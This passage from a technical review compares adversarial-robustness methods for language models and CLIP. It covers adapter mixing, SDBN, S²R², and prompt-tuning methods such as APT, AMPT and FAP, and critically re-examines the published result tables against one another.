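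Yang and Liu call the extra test time negligible compared with adversarial training. On SST-2, the extra time is 0.7 minutes per 1,821 reviews, so it would equal the time saved in training only after three to four million reviews.

### Mixing a clean adapter with an adversarial one

Training on attacked texts often lowers accuracy on ordinary ones. Nguyen and Le (2024), in *Adapters Mixup*, try to avoid this by training two adapters on the same frozen backbone, one on clean texts and one on attacked texts. Their method, AdpMixup, then combines the adapters' weights differently for each input:

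$$\theta = \theta_0 + \beta\,\Delta_{\text{clean}} + (1-\beta)\,\Delta_{\text{adv}}.$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the backbone, and $\Delta_{\text{clean}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{adv}}$ are the two adapters. The share $\beta$ depends on entropy, a measure of how uncertain a prediction is. If $H$ is the entropy of the clean model's prediction, and $H_{\min}$ and $H_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest values on 100 clean training texts, the first estimate of $\beta$ is

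$$\frac{H_{\max} - H}{H_{\max} - H_{\min}}.$$

For example, a two-class prediction of 95% to 5% has an entropy of 0.20, and one of 55% to 45% has an entropy of 0.69. If entropies on the clean texts ranged from 0.05 to 0.69, the estimate would be 0.77 for the first input and 0 for the second. The adversarial model gives a second estimate in a similar way, and $\beta$ is the average of the two. With one known attack, each input therefore goes through the clean model, the adversarial model and the mixed model.

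Nguyen and Le tested AdpMixup on five datasets with four word-swapping attacks, including TextFooler. The table gives averages for when the defender knows the attack in advance.

| Method | RoBERTa, clean | RoBERTa, attacked | BERT, clean | BERT, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean texts | 91.7 | 49.7 | 84.0 | 50.0 |
| Trained on attacked texts | 55.7 | 69.8 | 61.3 | 69.2 |
| One model trained on both | 89.8 | 65.6 | 81.8 | 61.1 |
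| Average of two whole models | 77.1 | 59.8 | 70.0 | 54.4 |
| Average of two adapters | 90.6 | 66.7 | 82.4 | 64.6 |
| AdpMixup | 91.6 | 71.4 | 83.2 | 66.4 |

Averaging the two adapters provides most of the benefit. Choosing $\beta$ for each input adds 4.7 points under attack for RoBERTa and 1.8 for BERT. AdpMixup also helps against word-swapping attacks that were not used in training. With RoBERTa, it scored 65.7% on these when trained on one other attack and 69.1% when trained on three, compared with 60.4% and 64.0% for one model trained on both kinds of text.

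Averaging whole models works badly, probably because separately trained weights end up too far apart, which is also why Rebuffi and colleagues' image networks could not be averaged. This shows that adapters are easier to combine, but it doesn't show that they are more robust. A fair test would keep two fully fine-tuned models separate and use entropy to weight their predictions, which Nguyen and Le did not try. They also do not state whether the single model trained on both kinds of text updated all its weights, so its results don't settle whether adapters are more robust than full fine-tuning.

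AdpMixup depends on the clean model's predictions being uncertain on attacked texts. This is plausible for attacks such as TextFooler, which stop as soon as the prediction changes and so tend to leave the text near the decision boundary. An attacker who continued until the model gave the wrong answer with high confidence would push $\beta$ towards the clean adapter, which the attack has already fooled. Nguyen and Le evaluated on prepared sets of attacked texts, which do not test this.

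### Small datasets and noisy text

Adversarial training can also help a model learn from few examples, a benefit that is easy to confuse with robustness. *Small Data, Big Noise* (Cohen, Simai and Shaham, 2026) combines adversarial training with LoRA, adapters and BitFit in a method called SDBN. For each batch, SDBN computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings, takes a single FGSM step that moves every number in the embeddings by $\varepsilon$, and updates the trainable weights using the altered embeddings. With LoRA, this made each training step 40% slower.

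SDBN uses an $\varepsilon$ of only 0.0001. For an embedding with 768 numbers, that is a change of length 0.003, compared with the length of 5 that Yang and Liu allowed. The two models' embeddings have different scales, but replacing a real word would still move its embedding much further than SDBN does. The method may therefore work mainly by discouraging overfitting. On Banking77, a set of customer questions in 77 classes, it raised the clean accuracy of BERT with LoRA from 66.4% to 72.9% when there were about 1,000 training examples. With all the training data, the gain was 0.2 points.

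Cohen and colleagues also applied SDBN to full fine-tuning. The table gives the gain, in percentage points, for the text model DeBERTa-v3 on a small part of Banking77. The last three columns are for test questions with random changes to their words.

| Method | Clean | Words replaced | Words deleted | Words swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | +23.6 | +18.8 | +18.7 | +17.1 |
| BitFit | +16.0 | +11.2 | +12.8 | +11.3 |
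| Adapters | +13.3 | +9.4 | +9.8 | +6.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | +1.3 | +0.9 | +0.5 | +0.8 |

Cohen and colleagues conclude that adversarial training works better with parameter-efficient methods when data is scarce. But they report only how much each method improved, and full fine-tuning may have improved little because it was already accurate. If LoRA's accuracy rose from 50% to 70% while full fine-tuning's rose from 80% to 81%, full fine-tuning would still be the better choice. The study also lists a single learning rate of 0.0001, and LoRA often needs a higher rate than full fine-tuning, so the LoRA models may have been undertrained without SDBN. All four methods improved more on clean questions than on noisy ones, which also suggests that the models learned the task better. None of the changes to the test questions came from an attacker searching for mistakes.

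Misspellings are a harder problem for this method. DeBERTa's tokenizer, which splits text into pieces before the model reads it, treats "card" as one piece but splits "crd" into "c" and "rd". One missing letter thus replaces a familiar embedding with two unfamiliar ones, far outside the range that SDBN covers. A variant called SDBN-h trains partly on real misspellings. It picks a type of edit, such as deleting a character, applies it at every position in the text $x$, and chooses the version $z$ with the largest value of

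$$\langle g, E(z) - E(x) \rangle,$$

where $E$ gives the embeddings. This estimates which misspelling raises the loss most without running the model on each one.

The next table gives accuracy on BLESS, a task about how two words are related, for DeBERTa-v3 with LoRA and 1,000 clean training examples.

| Training | Clean | Character deleted | Characters swapped | Character doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
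| Ordinary | 89.8 | 60.7 | 56.8 | 68.5 |
| SDBN | 89.8 | 60.8 | 57.2 | 68.7 |
| SDBN-h | 89.6 | 65.1 | 62.8 | 72.5 |

Altering embeddings made almost no difference, while training on misspellings added 4 to 6 points. This agrees with Yang and Liu's finding that training on altered texts protects better against similar alterations than training on altered embeddings does. SDBN-h may often miss the worst misspelling because its estimate is accurate only for small changes, and these edits change the embeddings a lot. Cohen and colleagues did not report results for SDBN-h with full fine-tuning.

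### Generated answers and summaries

For models that write text, Cohen and colleagues found altered embeddings less effective. Their third variant, SDBN-p, uses GPT-5.2 to write several versions of each training example and trains on the one with the highest loss. With the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen-2.5, tuned with LoRA on 200 questions from SQuAD, SDBN-p raised the share of exact answers from 47.4% to 69.0% on text with typing errors and from 58.0% to 72.8% on clean text. Some of this gain may come from more varied training text, written by a much stronger model. A comparison with training on a randomly chosen version would show how much choosing the highest-loss version contributes.

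Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, look at summaries instead. A summary can stay almost the same after a change to the source text and still get one important fact wrong. Their method, S²R², splits the model's output into segments, matches those produced from the clean and altered texts, and measures the drift $d_u$ of each segment as the distance between their internal representations. If there are $U$ segments and their average drift is $\bar{d}$, the penalty added to the training loss is

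$$\bar{d} + \frac{\log\left(e^{\beta d_1} + \dots + e^{\beta d_U}\right)}{\beta}.$$

When $\beta$ is large, the second term is close to the largest drift, so one badly changed segment makes the term large even if the others are stable. A further penalty keeps the LoRA matrices small.

Li and colleagues compared S²R² with R3F and SMART, two older methods that penalise changes in the output as a whole. All the models used LoRA, so the study doesn't compare LoRA with full fine-tuning. The source texts contained typing errors, synonyms or paraphrases, none chosen by an attacker. The table gives a combined instability score, where lower is better. Change in meaning between summaries of the clean and altered texts makes up 80% of the score, and the rest comes from changes in wording and in overlap with a reference summary.

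| Model and dataset | R3F | SMART | S²R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, CNN/DailyMail | 0.583 | 0.182 | 0.197 |
| BART, XSum | 0.419 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| T5, PubMed | 0.524 | 0.556 | 0.236 |
| Mistral-7B, PubMed | 0.467 | 0.442 | 0.495 |

The study reports 0.442 for S²R² on Mistral-7B, the same as for SMART, but its own formula and component scores give 0.495. With that correction, S²R² is clearly better only for T5, and even there the result is mixed, because typing errors cut the overlap with reference summaries by 32% for S²R² and 5% for SMART. A model can also score well on stability by writing nearly the same summary whatever the source text contains. The better evidence for S²R² comes from a transfer test in which BART was trained on news articles and then summarised biomedical papers. S²R² had an instability score of 0.194 in that test, compared with 0.333 for SMART.

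Theory supports small LoRA updates less strongly than these measurements do. Li and colleagues give an informal bound on how much an altered prompt can shift the model's attention, or how heavily it draws on each part of the source. The bound grows with the size of the LoRA updates, but they do not calculate its constants, and the output depends on more than attention. A second argument uses PAC-Bayesian theory, which relates a model's performance on new data to how far training has moved it from its starting point. This argument assumes that the LoRA weights are normally distributed with similar variances before and after training, and that the two LoRA matrices stay similar in size. Li and colleagues say that neither argument certifies robustness.

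The paper also reports a score equal to the measured instability plus a penalty for large LoRA updates. On CNN/DailyMail, S²R² beats SMART on this score, although its summaries were slightly less stable. This is unsurprising because S²R² trains the updates to be small.

None of these four studies measures whether a chat model keeps refusing harmful requests when someone rewords them, so they can't show whether LoRA or full fine-tuning is better at preserving refusals. Training a model to give stable outputs would help only if it already refused the original request, because a model that complied would learn to comply more consistently.

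## How are prompts trained to make CLIP resist image attacks?

CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with short texts, so a user can adapt it by training the prompt and leaving both encoders frozen. On an image encoder that had already been adversarially trained, trained text prompts raised average accuracy under PGD at 4/255 from about 10% to between 24% and 27%. Text prompts can do little for a standard image encoder because they don't affect how far an attack can move the image's embedding. Prompts inside the image encoder can affect this, and training them together with text prompts gave a standard CLIP some robustness at 1/255.

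### How a text prompt becomes a classifier

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which its developers trained together on 400 million pairs of images and texts. Each encoder turns its input into an embedding, a list of 512 numbers in the smaller versions. To classify pet photographs, a user writes a prompt for each breed, such as "a photo of a beagle, a type of pet", and runs it through the text encoder. If $z$ is the embedding of the image and $w_j$ is the embedding of the prompt for class $j$, CLIP gives class $y$ the probability

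$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\cos(z, w_y)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(z, w_j)/\tau)},$$

where $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings and $\tau$ is a constant.

Rescaling every embedding to length 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged and reduces the cosine to $w_j^\top z$. CLIP is therefore a linear classifier on the image embeddings, like a linear probe except that its weight vectors come from the text encoder. Changing the prompt changes the directions of these vectors.

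The usual attack on the image uses PGD to increase the loss for the correct class, which turns $z$ away from $w_y$ and towards the text embedding of another class. An attacker can also push $z$ away from its original position without using any text.

A two-class example shows how changing a text prompt can make CLIP resist an attack. Suppose embeddings are two-dimensional, so each can be described by an angle. The text embedding for "cat" is at 0° and the one for "dog" is at 90°, which puts the boundary between the classes at 45°. A cat photograph is at 20° and a dog photograph is at 100°. If an attack can turn an embedding by up to 30°, it can move the cat photograph to 50°, where CLIP classifies it as a dog. It can move the dog photograph only as low as 70°, where CLIP still classifies it correctly. A new prompt that moves the "dog" text embedding to 120° moves the boundary to 60°, so CLIP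 classifies both photographs correctly even under attack.

If the attack can turn an embedding by 50°, however, no prompt can protect both photographs. The attack can move the cat's embedding to any angle up to 70° and the dog's to any angle down to 50°, so at least one of them can cross the boundary wherever the prompt places it. The image encoder doesn't process the text prompt, so changing the prompt can't change where the embeddings start or how far an attack can move them.

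CLIP's real embeddings have far more dimensions, but a text prompt still can do no better than the best linear layer on the same rescaled embeddings. Hua and colleagues found that a linear probe on a standard CLIP encoder had no robustness on CIFAR-10. Image-side prompts, the vectors used in visual prompt tuning, differ from text prompts because they change the image embeddings.

### Four ways to train the prompts

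AdvPT fits a text prompt to embeddings of attacked images (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, *Adversarial Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, 2023). APT trains a text prompt by full adversarial training (Li, Guan and colleagues, *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness*, 2024). AMPT, also called MoAPT, trains several text prompts and mixes them (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models via Adversarial Mixture Prompt Tuning*, 2025). FAP trains prompts for both encoders (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models*, 2024).

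The last two columns of the table give accuracy under attack with hand-written prompts and with trained ones.

| Method | Image encoder | Target of the training attacks | Trained weights | Training images | Budget at test | Hand-written | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPT | standard ViT-B/16 | original image encoder, once | 16,384 | training sets | 16/255 | 13.6 | 37.0 |
| APT | robust ViT-B/32 | current prompt | 8,192 | all | 4/255 | 10.3 | 24.8 |
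| AMPT | robust ViT-B/32 | current prompts and their mixture | 65,536 plus a small network | all | 4/255 | 10.4 | 25.9 |
| FAP | standard ViT-B/32 | current prompts | about 420,000 | 16 per class | 1/255 | 1.6 | 14.0 |

*AdvPT's scores are averages over eight datasets, and those of APT and AMPT are averages over eleven. FAP's are for ImageNet, with PGD for the hand-written prompt and the stronger AutoAttack for the trained ones. For ImageNet, "all" means 100 images per class.*

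AdvPT has the largest gain at the largest attack budget, but its scores are not comparable with those of the other three because its attacker did not know the trained prompt, while theirs did.

### AdvPT: fitting the text to attacked embeddings

AdvPT attacks each training image once, with ten steps of PGD at 8/255 that push the embedding away from its original position. It stores the attacked embeddings $e'$ and has no further use for the image encoder. Training then adjusts 32 vectors $V$, which precede every class name, to minimise

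$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log \frac{\exp(\cos(e', w_y(V))/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(e', w_j(V))/\tau)}\right].$$

Training takes little compute because gradients pass only through the frozen text encoder. On a pet dataset, AdvPT took less than a tenth as long as adversarial training.

This saving limits the protection, because the attacked embeddings stay the same while the prompt changes. Suppose the stored attacks always moved cat embeddings from 20° to 50°. Training can move the boundary so that 50° counts as a cat, but this gives no protection against an attacker who looks at the new boundary and picks another angle.

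The main test used the same kind of attack as the training, with 40 steps at 16/255. This attack pushes embeddings away from where they started without using any text, so the resulting embeddings probably resemble the stored ones. It is also weak, since CLIP with hand-written prompts still got 13.6% right at this large budget. When Zhang and colleagues used AutoAttack to target the match between image and text, the hand-written prompts scored 0.0% on all eight datasets and AdvPT scored between 3% and 30%.

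AdvPT was also tested against RAP, a black-box attack that prepares adversarial examples on a separate ResNet-50. Average accuracy under RAP was 50.3% with hand-written prompts and 59.6% with AdvPT. But clean accuracy also rose, from 66.8% to 77.0%, so accuracy under attack was a similar share of clean accuracy with both (75% and 77%). Most of the gain under RAP came from a prompt that suited the dataset better.

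Zhang and colleagues trained a linear probe on clean images to check whether extra training data explains AdvPT's robustness. With ViT-B/16, the probe scored only 4% to 14% under the PGD attack, so clean data alone isn't enough for robustness. Training the probe on the stored attacked embeddings would be a closer comparison, and would also show whether the text encoder contributes anything.

### APT: attacking the current prompt

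Li and colleagues first measured how much the wording of a hand-written prompt matters. On a robust encoder, average accuracy under attack at 4/255 was 10.55% with "this is a photo of a" before the class name, 9.97% with the class name alone, and 8.53% with random letters. Training can search for better prompts far more widely than a person can.

APT is ordinary adversarial training in which the prompt's vectors are the only trained weights. Each vector has 512 numbers, the same as a word's embedding. The prompt usually has 16 vectors. All classes can share them, or each class can have its own, which multiplies the number of weights by the number of classes, to 8.2 million on ImageNet.

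Li and colleagues compared three training attacks, each with three PGD steps. The first altered the image to fool CLIP when it used the fixed, hand-written prompt "a photo of a". The second did the same using the current trained prompt. The third altered both the image and the current prompt's embeddings. Using the current prompt worked much better than using the fixed one, and altering its embeddings as well brought no further benefit.

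Li and colleagues started with an image encoder that was already robust. It had been trained with TeCoA, an earlier method that adversarially trains CLIP's image encoder on ImageNet with text embeddings as the targets. This training lowers clean accuracy. With hand-written prompts, a standard ViT-B/32 averages 61.9% clean accuracy on the eleven datasets, according to Zhou and colleagues, while the encoder trained to resist perturbations of 4/255 averages 33.0%.

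The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under 100 steps of PGD at 4/255, averaged over those datasets. All the methods use the same robust encoder.

| Method | 1 image per class, clean | 1 image, attacked | 16 images, clean | 16 images, attacked | All images, clean | All images, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompts | 33.0 | 10.3 | 33.0 | 10.3 | 33.0 | 10.3 |
| Trained pixels added to the image | 32.2 | 10.5 | 32.7 | 11.3 | 34.4 | 13.1 |
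| Linear layer | 19.2 | 8.5 | 51.5 | 22.9 | 54.9 | 27.5 |
| APT, shared vectors | 33.1 | 11.4 | 51.1 | 20.2 | 54.9 | 24.8 |
| APT, vectors for each class | 28.1 | 8.1 | 54.2 | 20.7 | 59.4 | 27.0 |

With one image per class, prompt vectors shared across classes do best, since they start from meaningful directions and have few weights to overfit. With 16 or more images per class, an adversarially trained linear layer is slightly more robust than either kind of prompt. This is expected because a text prompt is a linear layer with restricted weights. Prompts have the advantage in clean accuracy, with class-specific vectors scoring 4.5 points higher than the linear layer when all the images are available.

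Part of APT's gain in robust accuracy comes from fitting the prompt to the dataset, even without attacks. Li and colleagues also trained shared prompts on 16 clean images per class. On average, the adversarially trained prompts had 6.9 points higher robust accuracy than the clean-trained ones and 3.8 points lower clean accuracy. The clean-trained prompts must therefore have scored about 13.3% under attack, 3 points above the hand-written ones, so training on attacked images accounts for roughly 7 points of APT's 10-point gain.

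At 1/255, most of the gain in robust accuracy comes from better clean accuracy. With all the images, vectors for each class raised robust accuracy from 32.1% to 57.1%, but also raised clean accuracy from 45.2% to 73.5%. The share of correct answers that stayed correct under attack rose only from 71% to 78%.

The gain also varies widely between datasets. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the 16-image experiment, APT raised accuracy under attack from 8.7% to 37.5% on a dataset of 102 flower species, and from 10.3% to 12.3% on ImageNet. The encoder had already gone through adversarial training on ImageNet with hand-written prompts, so a new prompt could improve little there.

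Li and colleagues state that APT cannot effectively make a standard encoder robust, nor can trained pixels and a linear layer. They think this is because so few weights are trained. For text prompts, the number of weights is probably not the main obstacle, because training even 8.2 million weights on the text side would leave the image embeddings unchanged.

### AMPT: mixing several prompts

Zhao and colleagues argue that one prompt can't suit every adversarial example, and they tested adding capacity to APT with either more prompts or a longer prompt. On five datasets, four prompts of 16 vectors each beat one prompt of 64 vectors by an average of 4.3 points under attack and 6.4 points on clean images. Lengthening a single prompt didn't clearly help, which they attribute to long prompts being harder to train.

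AMPT therefore trains up to eight prompts and averages their text embeddings. If $w_j^k$ is the embedding of class $j$ under prompt $k$, the classifier uses

$$w_j = \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k(z)\, w_j^k.$$

The shares $a_k(z)$ add up to one and come from a router, a small two-layer network that takes the image embedding as input. Training minimises APT's loss with these mixed embeddings, and the attacks target the prompts and the router together. Since the shares depend on the image, the classifier is no longer linear. But its only input is still the image embedding, so if an attack gives a cat the same embedding as a dog, no mixture can tell them apart.

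Zhao and colleagues tested all the text-prompt methods on a TeCoA encoder and attacked them with full knowledge of the prompts. These averages over the eleven datasets are for 100-step PGD attacks at 4/255.

| Method | 16 images, clean | 16 images, attacked | All images, clean | All images, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompts | 33.1 | 10.4 | 33.1 | 10.4 |
| AdvPT | 53.0 | 13.1 | 58.8 | 15.3 |
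| APT, shared vectors | 51.1 | 20.3 | 54.9 | 23.7 |
| AMPT, shared vectors | 51.8 | 20.9 | 56.6 | 25.9 |
| APT, vectors for each class | – | – | 59.4 | 27.1 |
| AMPT, vectors for each class | – | – | 58.4 | 27.3 |

AdvPT scored 13.1%, about the same as prompts trained on clean images in Li and colleagues' experiments. On this encoder, attacking the images once in advance seems to add almost nothing to ordinary prompt tuning. This agrees with the poor results Li and colleagues got when they attacked a fixed prompt.

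AMPT's largest lead over APT, 2.2 points with shared vectors and all the images, is uncertain. More than half of it comes from EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, where AMPT scored 37.7% and APT 24.5%. Without EuroSAT, AMPT leads by 1.1 points. APT scored higher on EuroSAT under AutoAttack (29.8%) than under PGD, although AutoAttack should be the stronger attack, so at least one of the two evaluations was too weak or contains an error. Li and colleagues also reported a higher average for APT in the same setting, 24.8%. With vectors for each class, the two methods are nearly tied.

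The experiment that tests AMPT's parts separately has a similar weakness. On Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects, one prompt scored 56.8% under attack, a plain average of several prompts scored 59.2%, and the routed mixture scored 60.1%. Zhao and colleagues say these prompts have separate vectors for each class, but the single-prompt scores are identical to those of APT with shared vectors, so some of the improvement may come from switching to separate vectors. With shared vectors throughout, AMPT's lead on this dataset was 0.9 points.

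The same study includes a theorem that the router lowers the expected error. The proof relies on giving more weight to the prompts with the lowest error on the attacked image, but calculating that error requires the correct label. The router doesn't have this label at test time, so its benefit has to be tested experimentally. *TAME* (2026) instead tunes a mixture of prompts at test time.

### FAP: prompts in both encoders

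FAP starts with a standard CLIP, which classified 1.6% of ImageNet images correctly under PGD at 1/255. It adds two trained vectors to each of the first nine layers of the image encoder. A trained linear projection then computes two vectors for each of the first nine layers of the text encoder. Most of FAP's weights are probably in this projection, since a 768 × 512 matrix has 393,216 entries.

Let $z$ and $\tilde z$ be the embeddings of the clean and attacked image, and $p$ and $\tilde p$ the predictions that follow from them. Training minimises

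$$L_{\text{CE}}(p, y) + \lambda\,\bigl(1 + \cos(z, \tilde z)\bigr)\,\text{KL}(p, \tilde p).$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss on clean images. KL measures how much the two predictions differ, and the training attack takes two PGD steps to maximize this difference for the current prompts.

The factor with the cosine is unusual because it rewards the model for moving the attacked embedding further from the clean one. This need not do harm because an embedding, like the features of a ResNet-50, can move in many directions without changing the gaps between the class scores. Zhou and colleagues report that without this factor, some attacked embeddings stayed so close to the clean ones that the prompts learned little from them. But because the two parts are multiplied, the model can also lower the penalty without making its predictions agree more. For example, reducing the cosine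 from 0.8 to 0.5 cuts the penalty by a sixth if the disagreement stays the same.

Zhou and colleagues tested several designs on half the classes in each of the eleven datasets, with 16 training images per class. The table shows average accuracy on those same classes under 100 steps of PGD at 1/255. "Plain" means the ordinary classification loss on attacked images.

| Prompts | Loss | Clean | Attacked |
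|---|---|---|---|
| Image side only | plain | 31.7 | 14.4 |
| Both sides, trained separately | plain | 59.0 | 32.4 |
| Both sides, image vectors computed from text vectors | plain | 60.4 | 30.7 |
| Both sides, trained separately | FAP's | 70.1 | 39.0 |
| Both sides, text vectors computed from image vectors (FAP) | FAP's | 70.5 | 38.1 |

The loss matters more than the link between the two encoders, because separately trained prompts do just as well with FAP's loss. Most of the improvement comes from splitting the loss into a clean term and a KL term, which alone raised robust accuracy from 30.1% to 37.7% in another experiment. Adding the cosine factor raised it to 39.2%, but this further gain could be chance, since FAP's scores have a standard deviation of about 2 points between runs.

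When the image vectors were computed from the text vectors, training sometimes found a trivial solution in which the clean and attacked predictions matched but the classifier was poor. For example, if all the class prompts had the same text embedding, every image would get the same prediction, and the KL divergence between clean and attacked predictions would be zero. Computing the text vectors from the image vectors instead restricts the text side and avoided this failure.

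Image-side prompts look very weak on their own, partly because some training runs failed outright. With 16 images for each of the 37 breeds in a pet dataset, clean accuracy averaged 56.4% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 38.2 points. Two runs near 83% and one at chance level would give those figures. On a dataset of 101 kinds of food, clean accuracy was 1.1%, no better than guessing. Image-side prompts do better with much more data. After 49.9 days of training on all of ImageNet with one GPU, they were about as robust on other datasets as FAP was after 0.71 days.

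Text prompts alone fared no better on the standard encoder. Their clean accuracy reached 60.7% with 16 images per class, but robust accuracy did not improve as Zhou and colleagues added training images. Inserting FAP's prompts into more layers did raise robust accuracy. On a dataset of car models, it rose from 19.0% with prompts in the first two layers to 58.0% with prompts in the first ten.

FAP gives a standard encoder only limited robustness. On ImageNet, it scored 14.0% under two of AutoAttack's attacks at 1/255 and 7.0% at 4/255, and clean accuracy fell from 62.1% to 52.5%. *Revisiting the Robust Generalization of Adversarial Prompt Tuning* (2024) addresses the loss of clean accuracy with CAPT, which also has prompts on both the image and text sides and uses the original CLIP to guide training.

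## Do robust prompts match CLIP models whose encoder weights are updated?

Adversarially training the whole image encoder makes CLIP more robust than training prompts on a standard encoder, especially on classes missing from the prompts' training data. On such classes, an encoder trained with TeCoA and given hand-written prompts reached 41.6% accuracy under attacks of size 1/255, compared with 21.9% for FAP, which trains prompts in both encoders of a standard CLIP. The TeCoA encoder also had far more training data, so the method doesn't account for the whole gap. Trained prompts work best with an updated encoder, where they raise both clean and robust accuracy on the classes in their training data, but trained text prompts make that encoder less robust on other classes.

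### Three ways to update the image encoder

TeCoA trains the image encoder to match attacked images to the right text. If $z_\theta(x)$ is the embedding of image $x$ from an encoder with weights $\theta$, and $w_j$ is the embedding of a hand-written prompt for class $j$, TeCoA solves

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} \, -\log \frac{\exp(\cos(z_\theta(x+\delta), w_y)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(z_\theta(x+\delta), w_j)/\tau)}\right].$$

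APT minimises the same loss, but it trains the prompt that produces $w_j$ and keeps $\theta$ fixed, so only TeCoA can reduce how far an attack moves an image's embedding.

The loss measures only how well the encoder distinguishes the training classes under attack, so training can damage features needed for clean images or other classes. PMG-AFT is meant to prevent this by penalizing differences between the tuned encoder's outputs and those of the original CLIP.

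FARE drops the class labels altogether. It keeps the embedding of every attacked image close to the original encoder's embedding $z_0$ of the clean image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} \|z_\theta(x+\delta) - z_0(x)\|_2^2\right].$$

Suppose training brings this distance down to at most $r$ for every permitted change to an image. Making no change is also permitted, so the new clean embedding lies within $r$ of the old one, and prompts written for the original CLIP should still work. An attack can move the new embedding by at most $2r$, because the new clean and attacked embeddings both lie within $r$ of the old clean embedding. Neither property depends on the image's class, which is a reason to expect FARE to carry over to new classes. However, training enforces the condition only on the training images.

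All three methods produce an encoder that works with any prompt, so the user can add a class by writing its name. A linear output layer can't do this, and neither can APT when each class has its own vectors.

### A comparison with ImageNet as the training data

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared these methods with several kinds of prompt in *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*. They state that all training ran for five epochs on ImageNet, with two-step PGD attacks at 1/255. They then tested the models on ImageNet and nine other datasets under ten-step PGD at the same budget. AdvVP trains only image-side prompts. AdvMaPLe trains text prompts and computes the image-side prompts from them, while FAP does the reverse.

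| Method | What is trained | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | Nine others, clean | Nine others, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | nothing | 59.69 | 1.15 | 59.6 | 2.4 |
| TeCoA | image encoder | 34.89 | 18.89 | 33.9 | 21.1 |
| PMG-AFT | image encoder | 36.12 | 21.43 | 36.0 | 23.1 |
| FARE | image encoder | 48.79 | 14.00 | 46.6 | 17.8 |
| AdvVP | image-side prompts | 47.93 | 13.62 | 44.4 | 15.8 |
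| AdvMaPLe | prompts on both sides | 53.04 | 22.40 | 47.6 | 24.6 |
| FAP | prompts on both sides | 55.15 | 22.33 | 48.2 | 24.1 |

Image-side prompts alone score about 5 points lower than TeCoA in robust accuracy but 10 to 13 points higher in clean accuracy. Prompts on both the image and text sides beat all the updated encoders on both measures. FAP leads PMG-AFT in robust accuracy by only 0.9 points on ImageNet and 1.0 on the other datasets, but in clean accuracy it leads by 19 and 12 points.

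FAP's lead on the nine other datasets can't come from training on them, because it used none of their images. When FAP was trained on 16 images per class from each dataset, its average robust accuracy on the same nine rose to 36.1%, even though that test used 100 PGD steps instead of ten. Of the 13 points between this figure and PMG-AFT's 23.1%, 12 come from training on the target dataset rather than from using prompts.

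The gain from adding a text prompt to a robust encoder depends on the training data in the same way. With 16 training images per class from each dataset, APT roughly doubled average accuracy under attack at 4/255. *Learning What Not to Learn* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when APT was trained only on ImageNet, average accuracy on the ten other datasets rose from 10.9% to 11.7%.

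The attack succeeds less often against the updated encoders. On the nine other datasets, it overturned 36% of PMG-AFT's correct answers and half of FAP's. But PMG-AFT gives fewer correct answers before the attack, and on these figures FAP still gives more correct answers under attack.

FAP's advantage may also depend on the attack. On a dataset of pet breeds, FAP scored 43.9% under ten-step PGD but 30.2% under two of the attacks from AutoAttack. Liu and colleagues did not run AutoAttack on the updated encoders, but they did test PMG-AFT with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which directly reduces the gap between the scores of the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class. PMG-AFT's accuracy on the pets fell only from 41.2% under PGD to 39.3%. Carlini–Wagner and AutoAttack are different, so this doesn't prove that PMG-AFT is more robust, but FAP's 2.7-point lead under PGD is weak evidence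 that FAP is.

### Are the updated encoders in this comparison too weak?

Other researchers measured much higher robustness for TeCoA. *Revisiting the Robust Generalization of Adversarial Prompt Tuning*, the 2024 paper that introduced CAPT, reports results for a TeCoA encoder with hand-written prompts at 1/255. On ImageNet, this model scored 55.16% on clean images and 38.49% under attack, twice the robust accuracy that Liu and colleagues report. The next table shows average results over six datasets: ImageNet, Caltech101 and sets of pets, cars, food and aircraft.

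| Model | Source | PGD steps | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | Liu and colleagues | 10 | 37.5 | 23.0 |
| PMG-AFT | Liu and colleagues | 10 | 40.8 | 26.0 |
| FAP on a standard encoder | Liu and colleagues | 10 | 55.3 | 27.2 |
| TeCoA | *Revisiting the Robust Generalization* | 100 | 49.5 | 35.9 |

The better TeCoA encoder, which has all its weights updated, beats FAP by almost 9 points in robust accuracy, even though it was tested with a longer attack. It is ahead on all six datasets. FAP is about 6 points more accurate on clean images.

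Chen and colleagues also found TeCoA more robust than the first comparison did. They split ImageNet's classes into two halves, and under attack their TeCoA encoder scored 40.8% on one half and 44.2% on the other. Choosing among 500 classes is easier than among 1,000, but that is unlikely to double the score. Both groups followed the experimental setup for APT and may have used the same trained encoder, so this isn't fully independent confirmation.

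In the first comparison, fine-tuning CLIP on clean images, supposedly from ImageNet, lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 59.7% to 54.2%, whereas ordinary training on a dataset normally raises accuracy on it. This model and the three adversarially trained encoders may have been trained on different data from what the paper states, or the training settings may have been poor. In either case, the narrow lead for prompts is not good evidence that they match a well-trained encoder.

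FARE's ranking is uncertain too. It was less robust than TeCoA in the first comparison, but more robust in tests by Chen and colleagues at 4/255. On half the classes from each of ten datasets, their FARE encoder scored 21.0% under attack and 51.8% on clean images, compared with 16.4% and 41.9% for TeCoA. The encoders may have had different training budgets, so these results don't show which loss is better.

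### Classes absent from the prompts' training data

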